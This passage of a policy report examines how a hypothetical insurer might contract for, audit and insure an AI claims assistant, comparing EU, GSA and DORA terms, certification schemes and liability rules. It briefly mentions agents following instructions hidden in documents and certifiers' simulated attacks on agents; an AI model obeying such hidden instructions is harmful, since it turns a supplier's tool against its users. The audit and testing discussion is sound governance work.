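For this stage, Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to bring together staff with expertise in areas such as purchasing, security, privacy and law (memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). The team lists the risks and makes an early judgement about whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses, such as serving as the main basis for decisions about someone's access to insurance. The memorandum covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, but not national security systems or common products with some AI inside, such as a word processor.

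A private insurer could copy the method and add a senior claims adjuster, who can recognize a wrongly refused claim. The team should ask only for evidence that could change its decision. It would learn little from 300 yes-or-no questions answered by the bidder's sales staff.

The insurer should also ask which developer's model each product uses, on what terms the bidder gets it, and when the developer plans to retire it. A bidder that doesn't know probably can't promise much about the model.

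### Evidence with the bid

Vought advises agencies to seek demonstrations and tests that closely resemble real use. The insurer could give every bidder the same 100 past claims, 40 of them on long policies, with names removed and decisions withheld. It should also ask each bidder for a completed disclosure sheet.

Some bidders will offer an outside assessor's report. Desai advises buyers to check who the assessor is, what expertise they have, and what the assessment covered and left out.

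Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which earlier statements don't count unless the contract includes them. The insurer should therefore attach the bidder's answers and test results to the contract. If the bidder's lawyers object to including an answer, that answer may be unreliable.

### Documents and warnings

Few buyers need to write their clauses from scratch. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a voluntary template for public bodies, and IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* says it increasingly influences private contracts too. In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, has its own clause for large language models.

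**Documentation duty.** Under the EU template, the supplier must give the buyer technical documents and instructions at delivery, detailed enough for the buyer or a third party to check compliance. The supplier must update them at least after every substantial modification. The duty fails if nobody fills in the annexes. For example, the template leaves the required level of accuracy blank, so a buyer who doesn't fill it in has no figure to enforce. The duty also fails if a confidentiality clause stops the buyer from showing the documents to its auditor.

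**Notice of model changes.** The EU template is weak on notice because it gives the buyer new documents but no warning period. It also defines "substantial modification" narrowly, as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. The supplier will usually be the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

GSA's clause goes further, giving contractors seven days to notify the government of a material change that weakens safeguards, makes outputs less truthful or materially increases bias (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the government may hear about it after the change has done damage. When a contractor plans to replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to provide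 the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version.

The hypothetical insurer should ask for notice of every change to the model, instructions or filter, even if the firm thinks the change is immaterial. The firm may not know that a small change affects eighty-page policies.

**Incident notice.** The contract should define an incident by its effect on the buyer, such as a changed claim decision or an exposed claim file. Under the definition in the state frontier laws, the firm would have to report almost nothing. The deadline should run from when the firm first suspects an incident, since confirming one can take weeks. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would suit both sides.

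The EU template requires the supplier to have a procedure for reporting serious incidents but sets no deadline for telling the buyer. GSA's clause requires notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That requirement might not cover an accident that didn't violate the clause.

### The right to audit, and a report instead

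The EU template gives the buyer one audit per calendar year, and further audits after substantial modifications. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer pays any outside auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. The buyer may publish the conclusions.

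The fee rule discourages frivolous audits without protecting a supplier that broke its promises. But it could lead to disputes over whether one late document counts as a failure, so the parties should limit the exception to material findings.

An audit right most often fails because of the conditions attached to it. If the provider can demand 60 days' notice, approve the auditor and decide which records are relevant, it can delay the audit and narrow it until it covers very little. The clause should name the records and people the auditor can access, and should allow a faster audit after a serious incident.

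Many suppliers offer a third-party report instead. The insurer should accept one only if it is recent, covers the version and controls the insurer relies on, and includes the exceptions as well as the conclusion. The insurer should also keep the right to do its own audit if the report is adverse, omits something important or predates a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders to receive summarised or redacted reports of frontier audits, with full versions going to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. A customer that doesn't specify which version it requires may therefore get the shorter one.

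### Repair, suspension and termination

Under the EU template, the buyer's audit report sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The rest of the contract determines the consequences of default, so a buyer that attaches the template to a contract with weak remedies gains little more than a finding of default.

GSA kept the right to suspend use of a model at any time. Its June draft would have allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), that draft required the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to repair the fault before terminating for cause. This is fair for ordinary faults, but a buyer shouldn't have to keep using a dangerous system while waiting for a repair.

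An insurer often can't credibly threaten to terminate the contract, because it may need a year to replace the assistant. The insurer can more easily suspend part of the service, for example by giving claims on long policies back to staff. The contract should reduce the price during a suspension so that the insurer doesn't pay twice for the same work.

GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order's value. If decommissioning a $2 million order cost $700,000, the contractor would owe at most $500,000 and the government would pay the rest.

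### Acceptance, use and exit

The EU template requires the supplier to test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to do so in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The insurer could make final payment depend on a test of 300 claims on long policies, which the assistant would pass if it missed no more than eight. At the error rate in the firm's own test (9 in 60), it would miss about 45. The parties could agree to exclude long policies, at a lower price, until the assistant passes.

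Many software contracts treat a product as accepted if the buyer doesn't object within a short period or starts using it. If senior adjusters need three weeks to judge the test claims, a ten-day period would end before they finish.

The insurer needs permission to keep testing the system during use, since a supplier's ordinary terms may restrict automated requests. GSA's clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. Zava recommends trying this during a pilot, because a separate test connection may not behave like the real service. Zava also advises buyers to keep their own set of test cases. Without them, having time to evaluate a new model is of little use.

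For agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must also provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions and the sources the system retrieved. A similar record would show the insurer which policy page the assistant opened, but such a summary is, in the words of the GSA clause, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

Exit terms should cover evidence as well as data. The EU template requires the supplier to keep the logs under its control for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end. GSA requires permanent deletion of government data, including backups and any model weights trained on it, with written documentation. The supplier should hand over the logs before deleting its files, because otherwise, if a policyholder disputed a refusal six months later, no one might be able to reconstruct the decision.

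### Templates compared

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates how banks, insurers and other financial companies buy digital services. If the insurer operated in the EU, claims handling would probably count as a critical or important function under DORA, so the strictest contract terms would apply.

| | EU template for high-risk AI | GSA clause | DORA, for critical functions |
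|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered new GSA contracts since 19 October 2026 | Binding since January 2025 |
| Changes | New documents after a substantial modification | Seven-day notice of harmful changes; time to test a successor | Notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Incidents | A reporting procedure, with no deadline for telling the buyer | 72-hour notice of material violations | Help from the supplier, free or at a price agreed in advance |
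| Examination | Yearly audit with interviews and site access | Government tests of the deployed system | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit |
| Failure | Repair deadline, then default | Suspension at any time | Right to terminate after a significant breach |
| Supplier's suppliers | No duty to pass terms on | Terms pass to those who handle government data | Contract must set conditions for subcontracting |

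GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations that stays in effect as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The terms could still change. The clause covers AI that the government buys, not tools a contractor uses only internally.

None of the three covers everything the insurer needs. The EU template has the best audit clause and GSA the best terms on model changes, but only DORA gives regulators a right of inspection through the contract. In the US, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin in December 2023. Many state regulators have since issued it, and they expect insurers to obtain audit rights or audit reports from AI suppliers where appropriate and available. An insurer in one of those states can cite this expectation when it asks the software firm for an audit clause.

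Buyers can also choose too weak a template. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI and a light one for everything else, which would probably include the claims assistant. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticised an earlier light version for having no default terms on audit or corrective action. However, the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* argues that even the light version may be excessive for uses such as drafting marketing content that staff will check. A wrongly refused claim can leave a family without the money to repair its home, so the insurer would do better to start with the light version and add the full version's terms on audit and corrective action.

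### Many customers, one audit

The insurer could probably persuade the software firm to accept an audit, but not the developer. Suppose the developer has 50,000 business customers and each wants a yearly audit that takes five days of the developer's staff time. The developer would need more than 1,100 full-time employees just to answer auditors. Each visit would also create a security risk and might expose other customers' data. The auditors would ask for much the same records in different formats.

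This is a convincing argument against 50,000 separate audits, but it doesn't apply to a single audit that all the customers can use. It is also weaker for the software firm, because if 40 insurers each took ten days of its staff's time, the work would occupy about two employees.

In a pooled audit, several customers appoint one auditor and share the findings. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European financial companies that Deutsche Börse helped start, has audited large cloud providers this way. The detailed rules under DORA allow pooled audits and also let companies use certificates and outside reports. But for critical functions, a company cannot rely only on certificates and reports over time, and must keep the right to conduct its own audits.

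If sixty insurers shared a $600,000 audit, each would pay $10,000. That total is the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a basic frontier audit. The insurers would have to agree on a scope, and the largest would probably get most of what they wanted. An insurer with unusually old policies might still need its own test. If the shared auditor made a mistake, all sixty would rely on that mistake.

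A purchasing group could also negotiate the same clauses for all its members. The developer would deal with one set of lawyers, and would risk losing sixty customers if it refused. Because the members compete with one another, they should take legal advice and avoid discussing their prices and business plans.

Public buyers have the most power to set terms. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier audits when buying AI, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A company that produces an audit report for a government could offer it to other customers at little extra cost, if the contract allows. Private buyers can also copy clauses from public contracts, as Zava recommends.

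But governments can misuse the same power. GSA reserved the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining it. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the phrase could become code for rejecting suppliers over content that officials dislike. Public buyers should publish specific criteria, particularly when they can suspend a supplier at any time.

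### Passing duties up the chain

To reach the developer, the insurer has to require the software firm to obtain matching promises from the developer. Lawyers call this a flowdown, although here the duties move up the supply chain.

Suppliers objected strongly to the flowdowns in GSA's June draft. BSA, a software trade association, argued that companies selling services based on someone else's model would probably be unable to comply, and asked GSA to exempt most of them. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so a developer may have no contract with a company using its model and may not know that the company exists.

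GSA's final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The chip company Nvidia had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This approach works well for privacy and deletion but less well for disclosure, because a developer that never receives the customer's data may still be the only company that knows how it trained and tested the model.

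Even the US government accepted a limit on what it can require when an outside provider decides to retire a model. The contractor need only notify the government within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor when it becomes available.

### A schedule for the claims assistant

The insurer and the software firm might agree on these terms:

| Clause | The firm's promise | Can the firm keep it alone? |
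|---|---|---|
| Documents | Update the disclosure sheet before every release and let the insurer's auditor read it | Except for entries about the model |
| Model changes | Give 45 days' notice of any change to the model, with both versions available for the last 30 | No |
| Incidents | Give notice within 72 hours of suspecting that an incident changed a decision or exposed a claim file | Only for incidents it can detect |
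| Audit | Accept one audit a year and another after any serious incident, with records, private interviews and a test copy | For its own work |
| Outside report | Offer a report less than 12 months old instead of the yearly audit, if it covers the current version, long policies and the filter | Yes |
| Repair | Repair material faults within 30 days and allow a retest on new claims | Only for faults in its own software |
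| Suspension and termination | Let the insurer suspend any type of claim at once for a lower price, and leave if a fault remains after 60 days | Yes |
| Exit | Hand over logs and disputed files, then delete the rest within 30 days and document it | Only if the developer deletes its copies |

The promise about model changes is the riskiest one to sign. Suppose the developer's standard terms require 60 days' notice before it retires a model but let it update a current model without notice. An update could then put the firm in breach of its promise without the firm doing anything. The insurer could claim damages, but it would get no warning, and a small firm might be unable to pay.

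The best solution is for the firm to obtain the same promise from the developer, or to choose a developer that offers fixed versions. If it can't, the parties could replace the clause with one that the firm can keep:

> The firm will forward any notice from the developer within two business days. It will give the insurer 30 days to test a replacement model whenever the developer's notice period allows. If the firm learns that the developer has changed the model without notice, it will tell the insurer within one business day and repeat the agreed tests within five. If the assistant fails the tests for any type of policy, the firm will stop drafting decisions on that type and will not charge for the stopped service.

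It seems fair for the firm to bear the loss of income, even though it didn't make the change, because it chose the developer and can negotiate with it, while the insurer can do neither.

Even proper notice leaves the insurer little time to test a new model. Zava cites a model for which Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice of retirement. If the firm took two business days to forward such a notice and four weeks to adapt its instructions to the new model, the insurer would have about 30 days for its tests. If the new model then failed on long policies, almost no time would remain before the old one was retired, and staff would have to read those policies themselves.

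## Certificates, insurance and the cost of assurance

A supplier with forty customers can pay for one audit and show all of them the result. The main certificates and reports for AI suppliers are ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and each covers only part of what a buyer needs to know. Insurers could also encourage audits by charging careful suppliers less, but at the premiums quoted so far, the saving would rarely cover the cost of the audit. Some legislators have considered a bigger reward, legal protection for audited firms, but that would also make a weak audit more harmful.

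### Three products that buyers will be shown

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over customers' data | One AI agent and the controls around it |
| Examiner | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC tests the agent; an auditor that AIUC has accredited examines the evidence |
| Frequency | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Usually yearly | Yearly audit with quarterly tests |
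| What a buyer may not infer | That any product is accurate | That anyone tested the AI | That the certificate covers the buyer's version, tools and data |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks whether an organisation has policies for AI, assesses its risks, audits itself and corrects its faults. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as to those that make it. The hypothetical software firm could therefore hold a certificate that covers its own staff's use of chatbots but not the claims assistant. The scope statement on the certificate should show whether the assistant is covered.

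These certificates have a short track record. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells them, says the first American accreditation of a certifier came in September 2024. The British standards body BSI, which also sells them, has warned of a shortage of qualified auditors. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* reports that BSI also said AI developers themselves provide many of Britain's assurance services, which raises doubts about independence.

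SOC 2 is older and much more common. An accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over security, and can also examine those over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The insurer should ask for type 2. Even then, it would learn that the software firm restricts access to claim files, but probably nothing about missed exclusions.

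Some SOC 2 reports are poor. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants complain about software vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours and refer clients to small audit firms that sign large numbers of reports. One accountant describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. The accountants quoted compete with those firms, but a buyer can easily check for identical reports and see whether the auditor tested records or mostly took the client's word.

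### AIUC-1 and its owner

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. The controls cover faults that SOC 2 does not, such as an agent following instructions hidden in a document or using a tool without permission. This makes AIUC-1 the most relevant of the three for the claims assistant.

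*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) says that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the supplier fix them. It then attacks the agent with realistic test cases, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor.

AIUC therefore judges systems that it has helped to repair. The general ISO rules for certifiers forbid them to advise clients on the management systems they certify. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points to a wider conflict, since AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That answer is good only if AIUC bears a large share of the losses. According to Coverager's *Artificial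 Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC says that other insurers back its policies. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC has less reason to be strict.

The supplier also decides what counts as the agent. Suppose the software firm certifies the assistant without its connection to the policy database. The certificate would be genuine even though nobody had tested whether the assistant opens the right policy. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. He also warns that a supplier can meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

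The number of tests alone is not very informative. The accountancy firm KPMG obtained a certificate for an agent that interviews its staff about their expertise, after more than 900 tests found no critical or major weakness. The tests were chosen to provoke failures, so they don't measure the error rate in ordinary work, and they didn't cover KPMG's other AI. The KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI for the firm's US operations told CFO Dive that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

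### The accountants' joint offering

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body responsible for SOC 2, announced a joint product with AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, the product is being piloted and should launch fully in early 2027.

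The combination makes sense for a product like the claims assistant. An accountant could check whether a second engineer approved each change to the filter, and AIUC could check whether the filter stops hidden instructions. Quarterly tests are better than a yearly report, but a developer could replace the underlying model the day after a test, and customers would wait almost three months for the next one. A buyer still needs a contract that requires notice of such changes.

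Everyone promoting the offering has a commercial interest in it. The AICPA's members perform SOC 2 examinations, AIUC sells certificates and insurance, and Desai, who calls the offering promising, runs Schellman. She concedes that better methods alone cannot make a result credible. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Buyers of the new product should check which version of the criteria the accountant used.

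### When an audit pays for itself

Liability insurance pays when a supplier's product harms somebody else. Before selling a policy, the insurer can ask for test results, incident records and certificates, then set a price, insist on repairs or refuse to insure the supplier. It has more reason than most customers to read the evidence closely, because it will have to pay if the evidence is wrong.

Suppose the software firm asks a liability insurer for $5 million of cover. All the numbers here are invented.

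| | Without an audit | With a good audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim each year | 2% | 1.2% |
| Average payout | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected payout per year | $24,000 | $14,400 |
| Premium, if payouts make up 60% of premiums | $40,000 | $24,000 |

The audit saves the firm $16,000 a year in premiums. If it costs $50,000 in fees and $30,000 in staff time, the firm has a net loss of $64,000. With the same 40% discount, the audit would pay for itself only if the original premium were at least $200,000.

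Real premiums seem to be much lower than that. Agent Insured, an online market guide, puts the price of $5 million of AI liability cover at $15,000 to $45,000 a year in 2026. It is a weak source and calls the range an observation about a new market. But if the range is roughly right, waiving the entire annual premium would not cover the cost of an $80,000 audit.

An audit can still be worthwhile for other reasons. Suppose each incident also costs the software firm $500,000 that its policy doesn't cover, mostly in lost customers. Cutting the chance of an incident from 2% to 1.2% saves another $4,000 a year. If the audit also wins two customers who would otherwise refuse to sign, each worth $30,000 a year in profit, the firm breaks even. For small suppliers, sales are probably a stronger reason to be audited than lower premiums.

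An audit is much more likely to be worth its cost if insurers refuse to cover unaudited firms and customers refuse to buy from uninsured ones. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects insurers to make audits a condition of cover for both AI developers and companies that rely heavily on AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AIUC helps to fund his institute, and two of his co-authors work there.

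Audited firms may have fewer claims simply because careful firms are more willing to undergo an audit. That would still justify a discount, since the insurer only needs to predict losses, but it would not show that the audit prevented any. The $4,000 saving in the example is real only if the audit leads the firm to fix something.

### Policies and exclusions in 2025 and 2026

AIUC offers policies that cover up to $50 million in losses. A promotional profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join says that AIUC bases their price on the audit and covers losses from invented answers, leaked data, intellectual-property disputes, defamatory or harmful outputs, and faulty use of tools. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for voice agents. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports the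 company's claim that insurers agreed to offer the cover because of the certification tests, which consisted of more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

Other products cover narrower failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays for legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. The parties to such a policy need an initial measurement of the product's performance, which an audit could provide. Some sellers offer insurance alongside more ordinary security work. For example, Koop (2026) advertises help with SOC 2 preparation together with a cyber insurance credit of up to $100,000.

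Other insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude them. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to almost any use of AI in a company's products. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

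An exclusion could send suppliers to specialist insurers that inspect their systems, which would help spread audits. It could also leave suppliers without cover, and some might then be unable to pay valid claims. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide the insurers' requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Requiring cover would help injured people more, because a clear exclusion still leaves them without compensation.

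The insurance company in the example should read the software firm's policy before relying on it. A certificate of insurance may show a $5 million limit without mentioning that the policy excludes automated decisions, or that all the firm's customers share the same $5 million.

### Losses that insurance handles badly

Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims. They have few claims involving AI agents, and those may be little help in predicting claims from next year's agents. In practice, the 2% in the example would be a guess. If the true rate were 6%, the expected payout would be $72,000, almost twice the unaudited premium.

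Insurers face a harder problem when many clients use the same model. Suppose a liability insurer covers 1,000 software firms on the unaudited terms above. It collects $40 million and expects about 20 claims, costing $24 million. If the claims are independent, the chance that they will exceed the premiums is less than 1%. But if 300 of the firms use the same model and an update breaks them all, the insurer owes $360 million, or nine years of premiums. It could limit how many clients use any one model, but it has only a few frontier developers to spread them across.

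No insurance policy now on sale would cover a catastrophe. AIUC's maximum cover of $50 million is at most 5% of the smallest property loss that Illinois counts as catastrophic. A developer that would go bankrupt long before paying for such a loss also has little financial reason to insure against it. The United States requires each nuclear reactor's operator to buy private insurance against accidents, makes all operators contribute after a very large loss, and caps the total by law. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, but they would need to agree on what each should pay.

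Evidence from cyber insurance suggests that expectations for AI insurance should be modest. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that cyber insurance had done less to improve companies' security than policymakers had hoped. Insurers competing for customers had often asked them few questions. AI insurers could do the same when business is good.

### Fees, staff time and delay

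Few sellers of AI certificates publish prices. The available figures measure different things, and most are forecasts or rough estimates.

| Item | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Basic frontier audit (Brundage and colleagues) | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Deeper frontier audit (Brundage and colleagues) | $1 million or more |
| Meeting the EU's requirements for a high-risk system worth €170,000 (European Commission, 2021) | About €6,000 to €7,000 |
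| Verifying that such a system complies (European Commission, 2021) | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Setting up a quality management system from nothing (study for the European Commission, 2021) | About €193,000 to €330,000 |

The European figures come from the preparation of the AI Act, years before anyone had to comply with it. They also show why a low quoted price can mislead. A software firm with good records might pay a few thousand euros for verification, while one without a quality system might have to spend fifty times as much before the assessment begins.

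Staff time is easy to underestimate. If two of the software firm's employees spend half their time on an eight-week certification, the firm loses 40 working days, which at $750 a day costs the $30,000 in the earlier example. A deep review, such as METR's study of Anthropic, also takes months of the examiner's time.

Delay can cost as much as staff time does. If a customer won't start a $260,000-a-year contract until the certificate arrives, an eight-week wait costs the firm $40,000 in revenue. The firm can avoid some of this loss by starting the certification process early or by letting the customer use the assistant on low-value claims in the meantime.

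Audits are a heavier burden for small firms. An $80,000 audit is 4% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million, but less than 0.02% for one that takes in $500 million. Large firms also have compliance staff who already know how to answer auditors. Desai warns that smaller developers will be left out if they can't afford assurance. Customers who insist on certificates might then buy from a large supplier with a worse product.

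Matching the audit to the risk would help the most. KPMG advises that "not every agent" needs a certificate, and that testing should depend on an agent's purpose, authority, access and possible effects. This advice is credible because KPMG sells assurance and would earn more by recommending a certificate for every agent. The insurer could accept the software firm's own tests for a tool that sorts incoming mail, and require an outside audit for one that drafts refusals. A small firm shouldn't get a lighter audit just for being small, since a wrongly refused claim does the same damage whoever wrote the software.

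Public money can reduce the cost of assurance without lowering the standard. The EU's AI Act requires outside assessors to consider small companies' needs when setting fees. The UK government announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods with its 2025 roadmap. Governments could also pay for shared test sets. For example, insurance regulators could have experts mark the exclusions in 1,000 old policies, publish half of them for practice and keep the rest secret for audits. Taxpayers would be helping private companies, but suppliers would no longer each have to pay senior adjusters to do the same work.

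Suppliers can also reuse evidence, such as a log of approved changes, which is relevant to SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. If three separate examinations each took 20 days of staff time, and half of each covered the same records, preparing those records once would reduce the total from 60 days to 40. The later auditors should still check a sample of the shared records, because otherwise an error in the first examination would be repeated in the other two.

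### Legal protection as a reward

An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a presumption of reasonable care. The state's legislators dropped that provision, but it is still worth assessing because legislators elsewhere may try it.

Supporters can point to the premium calculation. If an audit costs $80,000 and saves $16,000 in premiums, most firms won't volunteer, and a legal benefit could make up the difference without compelling anyone. Liability for negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, and courts have hardly begun to decide that for AI agents. A legal benefit would reduce this uncertainty, because a small firm could follow a recognised standard instead of guessing what a jury will think years later. Since 2018, Ohio has used this approach for data breaches, giving companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence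 against some claims. If the legal benefit attracted enough firms and the audits were good, fewer people would be harmed.

The case against presuming that a certified firm took reasonable care is strongest when the audit is weak. Suppose the claims assistant misses a clause in an 80-page policy and the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a flooded kitchen. The family can't afford to dry out the house, a child becomes ill from the mould, and they sue the software firm. The firm's certificate is based only on policies of up to 60 pages. Under the presumption, the family would have to prove that the firm was careless, although the firm and the developer hold nearly all the evidence. Many families would give up or accept a small settlement before a court learned that the auditor hadn't tested longer policies.

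Legal protection for certified firms would also encourage firms to choose lenient audits. If the protection is worth $100,000 a year, a firm gains $20,000 from a strict audit that costs $80,000, and $80,000 from a lenient one that costs $20,000. Protection would also weaken the pressure from insurance, because a liability insurer that expects certified firms to win their cases has less reason to ask whether their products work.

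An AI certificate that takes four to eight weeks, from an assessor chosen by the supplier, doesn't justify the kind of legal protection that American law gives to fully reviewed medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a device after a full review blocks many injury claims under state law. In 1996 it had refused similar protection to a device cleared by a quicker route. The Court noted that the full review took regulators an average of 1,200 hours, and the quicker one about 20. Even the full review has missed dangerous devices, and the people they injured then struggled to get compensation.

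Legislators could offer a smaller protection. Connecticut, for example, shields companies with good security programmes from punitive damages after a data breach but still lets victims recover their losses. An AI law could give audited suppliers the same protection, limit it to the versions and uses the auditor examined, and withdraw it if the supplier hid evidence. It could also require protected firms to carry insurance that covers AI. The software firm would still have a reason to pay for an audit, and the family could recover the cost of its kitchen and the child's treatment.
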